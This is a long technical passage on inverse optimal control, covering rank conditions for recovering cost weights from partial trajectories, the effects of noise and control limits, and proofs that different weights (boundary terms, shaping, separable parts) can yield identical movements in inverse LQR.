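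The recovery matrix $H(t,l)$ has $ml$ rows and $r+n$ columns. The remaining multiplier is the gradient of the future cost with respect to the state. It contains all the information about the future that is relevant to the weights, so the analyst does not need to know when or how the movement ends. Jin and colleagues obtain the same equation for a free end, a fixed goal and an infinite horizon.

A system with one state and one control is small enough to check by hand. Let $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$, with features $x^2$ and $u^2$ and an infinite horizon. If the weight on control is twice the weight on the state, the optimal control halves the state at every step. Starting from 8, the states are 8, 4, 2 and so on, and the controls are $-4$, $-2$ and so on. Two steps give

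$$\begin{bmatrix} 12 & -8 & 1 \\ 4 & -4 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} w_x \\ w_u \\ \nu_3 \end{bmatrix} = 0 .$$

The matrix has rank 2, and its null space consists of the multiples of $(1, 2, 4)$, which gives the correct weight ratio of 1 to 2. If the analyst leaves out the last column and minimises the squared residual with weights that sum to one, the estimate is $(0.41, 0.59)$ instead of $(0.33, 0.67)$. With three steps, the estimate is $(0.37, 0.63)$. The error shrinks because the remaining cost shrinks as the state decays.

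### Why rank $r+n-1$ is enough

The theorem of Jin and colleagues applies if the candidate list includes all the features that the true cost uses. It may include others too. If

$$\operatorname{rank} H(t,l) = r + n - 1 ,$$

then every nonzero vector in the null space of $H$ contains the true weights, up to a nonzero factor, with zeros for the irrelevant features.

The true weights and the true last multiplier together satisfy the equation, so the null space has dimension at least one and the rank is at most $r+n-1$. When the rank reaches this value, the null space is a line through the true solution. Any nonzero vector on that line has a nonzero weight part, because that part is a nonzero multiple of the true weights.

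The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it also requires the last multiplier to be unique. Consider a driving model whose state includes the position of another car, which moves independently of the driver. The multiplier for that position never enters the equations for the driver's controls, so its column in $H$ is zero and the rank can't reach $r+n-1$, even if the driver's weights are unique. The weights are unique exactly when the rank of $H$ exceeds the rank of its last $n$ columns by $r-1$. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the other car's path as known data and remove it from the state.

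### What more data can do

When a new sample arrives, Jin and colleagues update the matrix by

$$H(t,l+1) = \begin{bmatrix} H_1(t,l) & H_2(t,l) \\ \Phi^u_{t+l} & B_{t+l}^\top \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ \Phi^x_{t+l+1} & A_{t+l+1}^\top \end{bmatrix},$$

where $H_1$ contains the columns for the weights and $H_2$ those for the multiplier. Adding rows to a matrix cannot lower its rank, and neither can multiplying it by an invertible matrix. The right-hand factor is invertible exactly when $A_{t+l+1}$ is. Under this condition the rank never falls as the segment grows. It rises when the new rows are independent of the old ones.

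The assumption that $A$ is invertible usually holds for a mechanical system sampled at short intervals, because the state changes little from one step to the next and $A$ is close to the identity. It can fail because of how the analyst writes the model. A cost on torque change depends on the previous torque, which the analyst can store as an extra state. The control overwrites the stored value at every step, so $A$ has a row of zeros and no inverse. Making the torque a state and its rate of change the control avoids the problem.

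If $A$ is singular, the rank of $H$ may fall because the last multiplier becomes harder to determine. This loses no information about the weights, since new equations cannot enlarge the set of weights that satisfy all of them.

If two different weightings explain the same trajectory, no segment of it is long enough to identify the weights. Each weighting, with its own multipliers, satisfies the equation for every segment, so the null space always has at least two dimensions. Jin and colleagues demonstrate this with a feature list that contains both $u^2$ and $2u^2$. With four features and two states, the theorem requires rank 5, but the rank never exceeds 4 however much of the trajectory they use. Only a different trajectory could help, and even that fails when one feature is a multiple of another, as it is here.

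### When a wrong model passes the test

The rank can also reach $r+n$, which the proof rules out if the model is right. *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect weight switches that occur at unknown times in a movement. The method slides a window along the movement. If the rank jumps to $r+n$, no single weight vector fits the whole window, so the window must contain a switch.

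The signal is not fully reliable. The same paper warns that a window that spans a switch can have rank exactly $r+n-1$. The equations then have one solution up to scale, but it may give the wrong weights for both phases. The paper calls this a degenerate recovery and reports that it is infrequent, because a few samples from the new phase usually raise the rank directly to $r+n$.

Such a jump can skip $r+n-1$ only if the system has at least two controls. Each new step adds $m$ rows, one for each control, so with one control the rank rises by at most one per step. It must therefore reach $r+n-1$ before $r+n$, even if the feature list is wrong. If the state in the small example had gone from 8 to 4 to 3, a path chosen without reference to any cost, two steps would still pass the test and give the weights a ratio of 3 to 4.

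A procedure that stops when the rank first reaches $r+n-1$ cannot detect this mistake. It is better to continue for several more steps and check that the rank stays there. If it rises, the features, the dynamics or the assumption of constant weights must be wrong. If it doesn't, that is some evidence for the model, since a wrong model could have made the rank rise.

### The shortest possible recording

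A matrix with $ml$ rows cannot have a rank greater than $ml$. The segment must therefore satisfy

$$l_{\min} \;\ge\; \left\lceil \frac{r+n-1}{m} \right\rceil .$$

Each candidate feature, even one that turns out to be irrelevant, raises the numerator by one. For a two-link arm with four states (two angles and two velocities) and two torques, three features need at least 3 steps and seven need at least 5. A movement whose successive samples provide nearly the same equations will need more steps.

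Exact rank is of little use with noisy data. Jin and colleagues therefore divide $H$ by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and compute

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1} ,$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the smallest singular value and $\sigma_2$ the second smallest. With exact data, $\kappa$ becomes infinite when the null space is a line. With noise, $\sigma_1$ stays above zero, and they accept a segment once $\kappa$ reaches a chosen threshold $\gamma$.

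A low ratio can mean that both singular values are tiny, so several weightings fit the segment almost equally well and more data might help. It can also mean that both are large, so no weighting fits and more data will not help. Checking $\sigma_1$ as well would distinguish the two cases.

The threshold also has no universal value. Changing a feature's units from radians to degrees rescales one column of $H$, which doesn't affect the rank but can change $\kappa$ considerably. Dividing by the norm corrects only for the overall scale of the matrix.

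### Partial observation of a linear system

Jin and colleagues first test the method on a linear system with two states and one control. The cost weights are 0.6 and 0.3 on the squared states and 0.1 on the squared control. With exact data starting at the first step, the rank reaches the required 4 after four of the movement's 50 steps, the fewest theoretically possible, and the estimated weights become correct at the same point.

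They then compare this with the inverse-KKT method of Englert, Vien and Toussaint (2017), which has no multiplier to account for the unobserved rest of the trajectory. When observation begins at the start of the movement, that method needs about 20 steps of data to recover the weights. When it begins at step 25 or 40, the method succeeds only once the data reach the end of the movement. The recovery matrix needs about 5 steps in all three cases. The comparison is a little unfair because the inverse-KKT method was designed for full trajectories, but it shows how much the extra multiplier can reduce the data needed.

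Later segments can be less informative. With the irrelevant feature $u^3$ added, segments starting at step 40 or 42 contain several samples that do not increase the rank. By then the state and control are close to zero, and the gradient of $u^3$, which is $3u^2$, is even smaller.

Exact data matters a great deal here. In an infinite-horizon version, a segment starting at step 8 again reaches rank 4 after four steps. The paper's reported feedback gain implies that the movement has two modes, one shrinking to 69% of its size at each step and the other to about 2.4%. The two are about equal in size at the start, but by step 8 the faster-shrinking mode is only about two trillionths the size of the other.

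A movement that contained only the slow mode would also be optimal for weights of about $(0.44, 0, 0.56)$, which put no weight on the second state and more than half on control. The numerical test can therefore find the true weights at step 8 only by using a component that no sensor could measure. The weights are identifiable from that segment in the strict sense but not in practice.

### A simulated arm with noise

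The second test uses a two-link arm whose links are each one metre long with a mass of one kilogram. The features are the two squared joint torques and the product of the torques, again with true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Jin and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to a movement of 100 steps and set $\gamma = 45$. They start an observation at nearly every step, lengthen it until $\kappa$ reaches the threshold, and average the results over the starting times. The theoretical minimum observation length is 3 steps.

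| Noise $\sigma$ | Average length, as a share of the movement | Average weight error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0001 | 8.1% | 0.40% |
| 0.001 | 12.6% | 0.81% |
| 0.01 | 33.8% | 0.85% |
| 0.1 | 70.0% | 0.71% |

The length hardly changes between the first two rows, while the error grows tenfold, in line with the noise. In the later rows, the length grows and the error stays below 1%. Jin and colleagues explain that the additional data compensate for the noise.

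The stopping rule probably explains much of this. The size of the noise roughly sets $\sigma_1$, while $\sigma_2$ limits how far the noise can turn the estimated vector. Waiting for $\sigma_2$ to be 45 times $\sigma_1$ therefore keeps the error at a few per cent or less, and more noise requires longer observations instead. Raising $\gamma$ makes the observations longer and the estimates better, though Jin and colleagues find little further improvement beyond about 200.

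The averages include only successful estimates. This matters most in the last row, because an observation that covers 70% of the movement must start within the first 30%, and most starting times are too late. The low error is an average over cases where the method found enough data, not the error to expect from an arbitrary piece of a noisy recording.

The next table shows what happens at $\sigma = 0.001$ when the list also contains irrelevant features, such as cubes and fourth powers of the torques.

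| Features in the list | Theoretical minimum, in steps | Average length, as a share of the movement | Average weight error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12.2% | 0.42% |
| 5 | 4 | 14.7% | 0.97% |
| 7 | 5 | 25.7% | 0.87% |
| 9 | 6 | 36.0% | 0.86% |
| 12 | 8 | 45.5% | 0.91% |

With 100 steps, the percentages equal numbers of steps. Going from 3 features to 12 adds 5 steps to the theoretical minimum and about 33 to the average length. The bound counts equations regardless of how different they are, but powers of the same torque are closely correlated over a short stretch of movement.

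The row with three features has the same settings as the $\sigma = 0.001$ row in the noise table. The lengths agree well, but one error is about twice the other, so differences between errors of 0.4% and 0.9% in these tables may well be due to chance.

These numbers come from the revised version of the paper, *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (*International Journal of Robotics Research*, 2021). In the 2018 version, the average observation length rose from 65 to 289 samples as the noise grew from 0.00001 to 0.001, and from 101 to 414 samples with four irrelevant features added. The theoretical minima in that version were also 3 and 5. Sample counts are hard to interpret without the sampling interval, since halving the interval doubles the number of samples in a movement without doubling the information. In both versions, the observation must be several times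 longer than the bound when noise is appreciable.

Irrelevant features were fairly harmless in these tests because no combination of them had the same effect on the movement as the true cost. In the walking simulations of Rebula and colleagues, one combination had nearly the same effect. The theorem's rank condition rules out exact substitutes for the true cost. The condition still holds when there is a near substitute, which only lowers $\kappa$.

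### Conditions from the minimum principle

The same reasoning works without discretising the movement. In continuous time the multiplier $\nu(t)$ and the weights satisfy

$$-\dot\nu = \Phi^x w + A^\top \nu, \qquad 0 = \Phi^u w + B^\top \nu .$$

The equation on the left is linear, so its solution is a known linear function of $w$ and the initial multiplier $\nu(0)$. Substituting this into the equation on the right gives

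$$K(t)\begin{bmatrix} w \\ \nu(0) \end{bmatrix} = 0 \quad \text{for all } t ,$$

where the recorded trajectory determines $K(t)$. The weights are unique up to scale if the matrix $\int K^\top K\,dt$ has rank $r+n-1$. For the acceleration–jerk reach, the columns of $K$ are multiples of jerk, the change in velocity, $1$, $t$ and $t^2$, of which four are independent unless the path is a cubic. This form needs only the third derivative of the recording, where the direct formula for the ratio needed the sixth.

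Molloy and colleagues use a discrete version of this. They run the multiplier equation forwards from an unknown initial value, so that the unknowns at every step are the same $r+n$ numbers, collected in a vector $\alpha$. Each step contributes a matrix $E_k$ with $E_k\alpha = 0$, and the method keeps only the running sum

$$S_k = \sum_{j \le k} E_j^\top E_j .$$

The size of $S_k$ does not grow with the length of the recording, and the analyst can discard each sample after adding it. Other methods based on the minimum principle estimate a multiplier for every step, so they have more unknowns as the recording gets longer. Processing the samples forwards in time requires the inverse of every $A_k$, which Molloy and colleagues acknowledge may be restrictive.

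With the first weight fixed, the estimate of $\alpha$ minimises $\alpha^\top S_k\alpha$. The minimiser is unique exactly when the matrix obtained by deleting the first row and column of $S_k$ is invertible. Noise will nearly always make this matrix invertible, even for a movement that contains no information about some of the weights, so a unique estimate from noisy data is not evidence that the weights are identifiable. The smallest eigenvalues of $S_k$ are more informative. The minimum value of $\alpha^\top S_k\alpha$ is also worth checking, since it would be zero for exact data and a correct model.

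### Limits on controls and states

Torques, steering angles and accelerations all have limits, and a control at its limit provides much less information about the cost weights than one inside its range. Inside the range, a small change in either direction must leave the cost unchanged to first order, which gives an equation in the weights. At a lower limit, the control can only increase, so optimality requires only that an increase not reduce the cost. The KKT conditions include a non-negative multiplier for the limit, and because this multiplier is also unknown, the sample no longer gives an equation in the weights alone.

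Suppose that the control in the small example can't go below $-3$. Starting from 8, the optimal control would be $-4$ without the limit, but with it the control is $-3$ and the state moves to 5. The next two controls, $-2.5$ and $-1.25$, follow the same rule as without the limit. Every ratio $w_x/w_u$ of at least 0.225 produces the same first step, so that step gives only a lower bound. The following two steps are inside the range and determine the ratio as 0.5. An analyst who did not know about the limit and used the first two steps as if they were unconstrained would infer a ratio of 0.1.

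Molloy and colleagues therefore exclude from the sum $S_k$ every sample whose control is on the boundary. They still use those samples to carry the multiplier from one step to the next, so the states there are still needed. By the same equation count as before, at least $(r+n-1)/m$ samples must have controls strictly inside the limits. If the control only switches between its limits, $S_k$ is zero and the method cannot estimate anything.

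This is somewhat wasteful when several controls have separate limits. If the shoulder torque is at its maximum but the elbow torque is not, the elbow still provides a valid equation, which Molloy and colleagues discard with the rest of the sample. The inequalities cannot raise the rank, but they can exclude some of the weights that satisfy the equations, as the lower bound of 0.225 does.

A limit on the state, such as the end of a joint's range or the edge of a lane, affects the calculation differently. The control is still free, so its equation remains, but the limit adds an unknown force to the multiplier equation:

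$$\nu_k = \Phi^x_k w + A_k^\top \nu_{k+1} + c_k\,\mu_k ,$$

where $c_k$ is the gradient of the limit and $\mu_k \ge 0$ is its multiplier. Each step against the limit therefore brings $m$ equations and one new unknown. With a single control the gain is zero, however long the system stays there. With two controls, one equation per step remains, so an arm sliding along a surface may still reveal something about its weights through its motion in the free direction.

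## Proofs that different weights can produce the same trajectories

The rank conditions apply to one recording at a time. For some weights, they fail on every recording of a task, however long or varied, because changing these weights never changes which movement is optimal. Scale invariance is the simplest case.

### Cost terms that depend only on the endpoints

Suppose that an analyst adds velocity times acceleration to the list of features. Its integral is

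$$\int_0^T \dot q\,\ddot q\,dt = \tfrac12\left(\dot q(T)^2 - \dot q(0)^2\right).$$

The integral of acceleration over a movement is the change in velocity. If the task fixes the velocities at both ends, this integral is the same for every permitted movement, so its weight can take any value without changing which trajectory is optimal. The same is true of position times velocity when the task fixes the end positions, because it integrates to half the change in squared position. The integral of position times acceleration does vary between movements, but for movements that start and end at rest it equals minus the integral of squared velocity, so this feature duplicates squared velocity.

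Mechanical work is a less obvious example. On an arm without friction, joint torque times joint velocity, summed over the joints and integrated over time, equals the change in kinetic and potential energy. Every route between two fixed postures at rest therefore requires the same net work, so a reach between them gives no information about the weight a person puts on net work. Taking the absolute value of the power at each joint makes the feature informative, because absorbed energy then adds to the total instead of subtracting from it. Leaving the final posture free also makes it informative. In the pointing task of Berret and colleagues, for example, net work varies with the height at which the hand meets the bar.

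In *How Humans Fly*, Ajami, Gauthier and colleagues infer a pilot's cost from flight paths and find that they can recover the cost of the control only up to a linear term. If the control is the rate of turn, for instance, a linear term integrates to a multiple of the total change of heading, which depends only on the headings at the start and end of the flight.

*On inverse optimal control via polynomial optimization* (2017) gives the general rule. If a smooth function $\psi(t,x)$ of time and state is zero at every permitted final state, adding its rate of change along the trajectory to the running cost changes the total cost by $-\psi(0,x_0)$. This change depends only on the starting state $x_0$, so the same trajectory remains optimal.

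Sampling can disguise such a term. In the discretised arm model, where $\dot q_{k+1} = \dot q_k + \Delta t\,\ddot q_k$,

$$\sum_k \dot q_k\,\ddot q_k = \frac{\dot q_N^2 - \dot q_0^2}{2\Delta t} - \frac{\Delta t}{2}\sum_k \ddot q_k^{\,2} .$$

The feature is no longer constant, but it now duplicates squared acceleration. With $\Delta t = 0.01$ seconds, putting about 0.5% of the weight on squared acceleration and 99.5% on velocity times acceleration makes every permitted movement cost the same. If the analyst computes accelerations by differencing the recorded velocities, these weights leave no residual even on noisy data, whereas the true weights usually leave some. Residual estimation would therefore select these meaningless weights over the true ones.

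### A point mass with a quadratic cost

In inverse LQR the same ambiguity affects an entry of the state weight matrix $Q$. Let a unit mass have position $x$ and velocity $v$, and let the control $u$ be the force on it, so that $\dot x = v$ and $\dot v = u$. The target is at zero and the cost is

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(q_1x^2 + 2q_{12}\,xv + q_2v^2 + u^2\right)dt .$$

The control weight $R$ is 1, which removes the scale ambiguity. Write the dynamics as $\dot{\mathbf x} = A\mathbf x + Bu$, with the state $\mathbf x = (x,v)$. The standard solution, which Yu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *A Convex Optimization Approach to Model-Free Inverse Optimal Control with Provable Convergence*, take as their starting point, is linear feedback:

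$$u = -K\mathbf x, \qquad K = R^{-1}B^\top P, \qquad A^\top P + PA - PBR^{-1}B^\top P + Q = 0 .$$

The equation for the symmetric matrix $P$ is the Riccati equation. For the point mass its three distinct entries give

$$p_{12}^2 = q_1, \qquad p_{22}^2 = q_2 + 2p_{12}, \qquad p_{11} = p_{12}\,p_{22} - q_{12} .$$

The gains are $k_1 = p_{12}$ and $k_2 = p_{22}$, so

$$k_1 = \sqrt{q_1}, \qquad k_2 = \sqrt{q_2 + 2\sqrt{q_1}} ,$$

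and inverting these formulas gives

$$q_1 = k_1^2, \qquad q_2 = k_2^2 - 2k_1 .$$

The weight $q_{12}$ affects only $p_{11}$, which enters the minimum cost but not the gains. If the mass follows $u = -2x - 3v$, then $q_1 = 4$ and $q_2 = 5$, while $q_{12}$ can take any value between about $-4.47$ and $4.47$ without making the state cost negative anywhere. Recordings from any number of starting states would still determine only the two gains, because $q_{12}$ again contributes only a boundary term. The mass comes to rest at the target, so $\int 2q_{12}\,xv\,dt = -q_{12}\,x_0^2$ whatever route it takes.

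If the cost may also contain products of state and control, even the weight on velocity becomes ambiguous. The control law above is optimal for the cost

$$(u + 2x + 3v)^2 = u^2 + 4x^2 + 9v^2 + 4xu + 6vu + 12xv ,$$

since following it keeps this cost at zero. The terms in $vu$ and $xv$ integrate to boundary values, and $4xu$ integrates to a boundary value minus $4\int v^2\,dt$. What remains is $u^2 + 4x^2 + 5v^2$, the cost found by inverting the gains. The velocity weight is 9 in one version and 5 in the other, yet both costs produce the same movements.

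Some researchers accept this ambiguity. Yu and colleagues look for any solution that reproduces the expert's behaviour. In *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Problem with Poisson Jumps*, Du, Li and colleagues (2026) choose a control weight, which may differ from the expert's, and look for a state weight that gives the expert's feedback gain.

### The shaping ambiguity

For a movement of duration $T$, the cost usually includes a penalty on the final state:

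$$J = \mathbf x(T)^\top H\,\mathbf x(T) + \int_0^T \left(\mathbf x^\top Q\,\mathbf x + u^\top R\,u\right)dt .$$

Take a symmetric matrix $S$ with $SB = 0$. Along any movement,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\mathbf x^\top S\,\mathbf x\right) = \mathbf x^\top\left(SA + A^\top S\right)\mathbf x + 2\,\mathbf x^\top SB\,u ,$$

and the last term vanishes. Replacing $Q$ by $Q + SA + A^\top S$ and $H$ by $H - S$ therefore changes the cost by $-\mathbf x_0^\top S\,\mathbf x_0$. No control can affect this amount, so the optimal control stays the same for every starting state and duration.

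A nonzero $S$ exists whenever there are fewer controls than states. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* proves that some of the alternatives are valid costs. If $Q$ is positive definite, it stays positive definite after a small enough change, and choosing the right sign for the change keeps $H$ positive semidefinite.

For the point mass, $S$ can contain only a single number $s$, in the position entry. The change then adds $s$ to $q_{12}$ and subtracts $s$ from the terminal weight on position, $h$. With no other terminal weights, the gains at a short time $\varepsilon$ before the end are approximately

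$$k_1 \approx (h + q_{12})\,\varepsilon, \qquad k_2 \approx q_2\,\varepsilon ,$$

so the recording reveals the sum $h + q_{12}$ but not its parts.

Suppose a person has $h = 3$ and $q_{12} = 0$. An analyst who assumes $h = 0$ will find $q_{12} = 3$ and predict every movement perfectly. The analyst will conclude that the person minds moving away from the target at every moment, when the person cares about where the movement ends. If a new task removes the penalty on the final position, the two costs predict different movements.

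Having the demonstrator hold an object does not resolve this ambiguity, although it could separate the weights on acceleration and torque. Velocity is the rate of change of position whatever the mass, so the integral of $xv$ over time still depends only on the initial and final positions. The analyst has to know something about the terminal cost from another source, or observe a task in which the final position clearly has no consequences.

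With $n$ states and $m$ independent controls, the matrices $S$ form a space of dimension $(n-m)(n-m+1)/2$, so the number of free directions grows quadratically with $n-m$. For a linear model of a two-joint arm with two torques, this space has 3 dimensions, and $Q$ has 10 distinct entries. If the model also includes joint accelerations as states and uses jerks as controls, the space has 10 dimensions and $Q$ has 21 distinct entries.

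### Separable problems

If horizontal and vertical motion share no dynamics, constraint or cost term, the total cost is $w_xJ_x + w_yJ_y$, and the two parts can be minimised separately, so the optimal path does not depend on $w_x/w_y$. The weights of each part can be rescaled independently without changing the path, and normalising the whole weight vector removes only one of these two degrees of freedom. The matrix $M$ of the rank theorems splits into two blocks, so its rank is at most $r-2$ for $r$ features, but a unique solution requires rank $r-1$.

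A hand that moves in the plane to minimise weighted squared jerk can follow the same trajectory under different weights. With fixed endpoints at rest and a fixed duration, both coordinates follow the same minimum-jerk profile, so the hand moves in a straight line even if vertical jerk is weighted a thousand times as heavily as horizontal jerk.

A constraint that involves both directions can reveal the ratio. Let the hand start at the origin and stop anywhere on the slanted line $x + y = 1$. Its minimum cost for reaching the point $(X,Y)$ in a fixed time is proportional to $w_xX^2 + w_yY^2$, so the best endpoint is

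$$X = \frac{w_y}{w_x + w_y}, \qquad Y = \frac{w_x}{w_x + w_y} .$$

With equal weights, the hand stops halfway along the line, at $(0.5, 0.5)$. If the weight on horizontal jerk is three times the weight on vertical jerk, it stops at $(0.25, 0.75)$. With a vertical bar, the hand would move horizontally for any weights, so the optimal movement would reveal nothing about their ratio. The scatter of repeated movements may also carry information about the ratio.

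A system's separate parts may not be visible in the analyst's coordinates. For example, two equal masses joined by a spring affect each other, but their average position and the distance between them evolve independently. If both masses have the same costs, the average motion and the relative motion form separate problems.

Jean and Maslovskaya (2018), in *Inverse Optimal Control Problem*, examined whether separability is the only remaining obstacle to identifying the cost in finite-horizon linear-quadratic problems. They replaced each cost with a standard representative and proved that, among these representatives, the cost is either unique or has a special structure. *Inverse optimal control problem in the non autonomous linear-quadratic case* (Jean and Maslovskaya, 2024) describes this structure as a product, meaning that the problem splits into independent parts, and extends the result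 to dynamics and costs that vary over time.

The 2024 version of the standard cost is $(u + K_+\mathbf x)^\top R\,(u + K_+\mathbf x)$, where $K_+$ is the gain that would steer the system stably to zero. The square in the point-mass example has this form. The optimal movements determine $K_+$, so only $R$ is unknown. With one control and constant weights, $R$ is a single number, so the standard cost is unique up to scale. With several controls, separate parts of the cost can have different scales.

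Jean and Maslovskaya also prove that, when dynamics and cost do not change over time, uniqueness is generic, meaning that it holds for all but exceptional problems. However, modellers often choose exceptional problems, such as minimum jerk in each coordinate, because they are simple. The weights of a nearly separable problem may also be unique but hard to estimate. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows every optimal movement between every pair of states, for every duration. It establishes uniqueness only for the standard cost, and rewriting that cost in terms of $Q$, $R$ and $H$ brings back the shaping ambiguity.

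Jean and Maslovskaya (2019), in *Injectivity of the inverse optimal control problem for control-affine systems*, give a general method for studying quadratic costs in nonlinear systems where the control enters the dynamics linearly, as torque does in an arm, and describe the non-unique cases for a special subclass. In the 2024 paper, they relate such problems to linear ones by linearising around an optimal movement. Under suitable controllability conditions, if two costs share the same optimal movements in the nonlinear problem, their linearised versions also share theirs. This is one reason the time-varying linear case matters for arms and other nonlinear systems.

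### Kalman's test, and uniqueness over a finite horizon

Kalman stated and solved the inverse LQR problem for one control and an infinite horizon in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). He asked for all quadratic costs that make a given control law optimal, so the problem allowed for more than one solution from the beginning.

His main result is a test of whether any such cost exists. A stable control law is optimal exactly when its return difference, $1 + K(i\omega I - A)^{-1}B$, has absolute value at least 1 at every frequency $\omega$. For the point mass, its squared absolute value is

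$$1 + \frac{k_2^2 - 2k_1}{\omega^2} + \frac{k_1^2}{\omega^4} = 1 + \frac{q_2}{\omega^2} + \frac{q_1}{\omega^4} .$$

The law therefore passes if $k_2^2 \ge 2k_1$. For example, $u = -2x - v$ brings the mass to the target but would need $q_2 = -3$, so no admissible quadratic cost makes it optimal. The frequency response depends on $q_1$ and $q_2$ but not on $q_{12}$.

A finite horizon can provide the missing information because the feedback gains change as the end approaches. In *Inverse Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Linear Quadratic Regulators*, Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2019) give sufficient conditions for exact states and controls to determine the cost. They also prove that their estimator converges to the true cost when the observations contain zero-mean noise.

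The idea is easiest to see in continuous time with known dynamics, $R$ and $H$. Suppose that two state weight matrices give the same gains at all times. Let $\Delta Q$ be their difference, and $\Delta P(t)$ the difference between the corresponding Riccati solutions. Equal gains imply $B^\top\Delta P(t) = 0$ throughout. Subtracting the two Riccati equations gives

$$-\Delta\dot P = A^\top\Delta P + \Delta P\,A + \Delta Q, \qquad \Delta P(T) = 0 .$$

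At the final time $T$, this reduces to $\Delta\dot P(T) = -\Delta Q$, so $B^\top\Delta Q = 0$. Differentiating once more gives $B^\top A^\top\Delta Q = 0$, and further derivatives give the same equation with higher powers of $A^\top$. If the controls can steer the system to any state, the columns of $B, AB, A^2B, \dots$ span the whole state space, so $\Delta Q$ must be zero.

This recovers all of $Q$, including $q_{12}$, but only because the terminal weight $H$ is known. If $H$ could also vary, $\Delta P(T)$ need not be zero, and the first step of the argument would fail.

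### Three indices for a finite-horizon problem

*Structure and Conditioning* requires even more, since it also treats the dynamics as unknown. It assumes $H = \alpha Q$ with $\alpha$ known, instead of assuming a known terminal weight, and fixes the overall scale by making the diagonal entries of $R$ sum to the number of controls. Three indices measure whether the data are rich enough for each step of the reconstruction.

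The index $c_X$ is the lowest value that the smallest eigenvalue of $X(t)X(t)^\top$ reaches during the movement, where the columns of $X(t)$ are the states of all demonstrations at time $t$. If $c_X$ is positive, the demonstrated states span the state space at every moment, so the states and controls determine the gain $K(t)$. A positive $c_X$ requires at least as many demonstrations as there are state variables.

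The index $c_{AB}$, needed only when the dynamics $A$ and $B$ are unknown, measures how much the gain $K(t)$ varies. The recordings show only the combined dynamics $A - BK(t)$, and if $K$ were constant, many pairs $A$ and $B$ would give the same combination. Let $\Delta K(t)$ be the deviation of the gain from its time average. Then $c_{AB}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\int\Delta K\,\Delta K^\top dt$, and given $K(t)$ and the combined dynamics, the pair $A$, $B$ is unique exactly when $c_{AB}$ is positive. Any variation in the gain is enough when there is one control, but with several, the gain must vary for every combination of controls.

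The index $c_{QRH}$ concerns the cost. It is the smallest size of the residual $B^\top P(t) - RK(t)$ produced by any unit-size change in $Q$ and $R$ that preserves the normalisation and the tie between $Q$ and $H$. If the index is zero, some such change leaves no residual, and the weights are not unique, at least when the true $Q$ is positive definite. If both $c_{AB}$ and $c_{QRH}$ are positive and the starting states span the state space, the data determine the dynamics and the normalised cost.

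Requiring $H$ to be a multiple of $Q$ rules out shaping, because shaping changes the two matrices differently. For the point mass, it changes $q_{12}$ in $Q$ but the position entry in $H$, so $H$ cannot remain a multiple of $Q$. The requirement also rules out shaping for any other system whose controls can reach every state.

The tie $H = \alpha Q$ does not make the weights unique by itself. A counterexample is two equal masses with identical costs, joined by a spring, whose true cost satisfies the tie. Multiplying the whole cost of the average motion by 1.2 and that of the relative motion by 0.8 preserves both the tie and the normalisation of $R$. The optimal movements stay the same, so $c_{QRH}$ is zero. The paper's own two-mass example assigns the two masses different costs, which breaks this symmetry.

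The paper's method was tested on simulated movements lasting 2 seconds. When the signal had 1,000 times the power of the noise (30 decibels), the median squared error in $Q$ and $R$ for the two-mass system fell from 0.0635 with 30 demonstrations to 0.0163 with 1,000. Relative to the size of the true weights, these correspond to errors of about 10% and 5%. If independent errors had averaged out, 33 times as many demonstrations would have reduced the error to below 2%. The paper's consistency theorem requires the smoothed measurement errors and the sampling interval to shrink to zero, which more demonstrations alone can't achieve.

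A second test, on a fixed system with four states and two controls, compared the method with one that fits the dynamics by ordinary least squares and is otherwise the same. Each used 16 demonstrations at the same noise level. Taking square roots of the reported median errors gives:

| Method | Error in the weights | Error in the predicted states and controls |
|---|---|---|
| Using the variation in the gain | 10% | 3.5% |
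| Ordinary least squares for the dynamics | 23% | 35% |

The prediction error can be smaller or larger than the error in the weights because it also depends on the estimated dynamics.

The same system was used to test whether the indices warn of poor estimates. In one condition, the method was given only 0.2 seconds of a 4-second movement, with eight demonstrations and small starting states. All three indices were low, with $c_{QRH}$ zero to the reported precision, and the predicted states and controls were almost entirely wrong. In another condition, the method used whole 2-second recordings to estimate the dynamics, but only the first 3% of the movement to estimate the cost. The estimated dynamics remained accurate, but $c_{QRH}$ dropped to 0.056 and the estimated cost became much worse.

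The early parts of a long movement contain little information about the terminal weight, because its influence on the gain fades quickly with distance from the end. For a point mass with long-run gains of 2 and 3, this influence falls by a factor of about 7 for every second before the end. Four seconds before the end, it is roughly 0.03% of its final size, and the problem is nearly the same as one with an infinite horizon, in which $q_{12}$ has no effect. One could still identify $q_{12}$ from exact data, but not from real data.

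### Assumptions that make the weights unique

Each of the usual restrictions removes some ambiguities and leaves others.

| Assumption | What it settles | What it can leave open |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ is diagonal | $q_{12}$ for the point mass | Relative weights of separate parts; shaping in some other coordinates |
| $R$ is known | Overall scale and relative weights of separate parts | Shaping |
| The terminal weight is zero | Shaping | Overall scale and relative weights of separate parts |
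| The terminal weight is a known multiple of $Q$ | Shaping, if the controls can reach every state | Overall scale and relative weights of separate parts |

Whether $Q$ is diagonal depends on the coordinates. If we describe the point mass by $x+v$ and $x-v$, with a separate weight on the square of each, $Q$ is diagonal in these coordinates, but only the sum of the two weights is identifiable. This is because the difference between the two squares is $4xv$, which has no effect on the infinite-horizon movement. A diagonal matrix may be a reasonable simplification for position and velocity, but imposing it does not show that the person's $q_{12}$ is zero.

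The same applies to a known $R$. In the planar jerk example, the controls are the two jerks, so fixing $R$ means choosing $w_x/w_y$ in advance. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* also treats strong prior knowledge of the cost's form as necessary for a unique solution.

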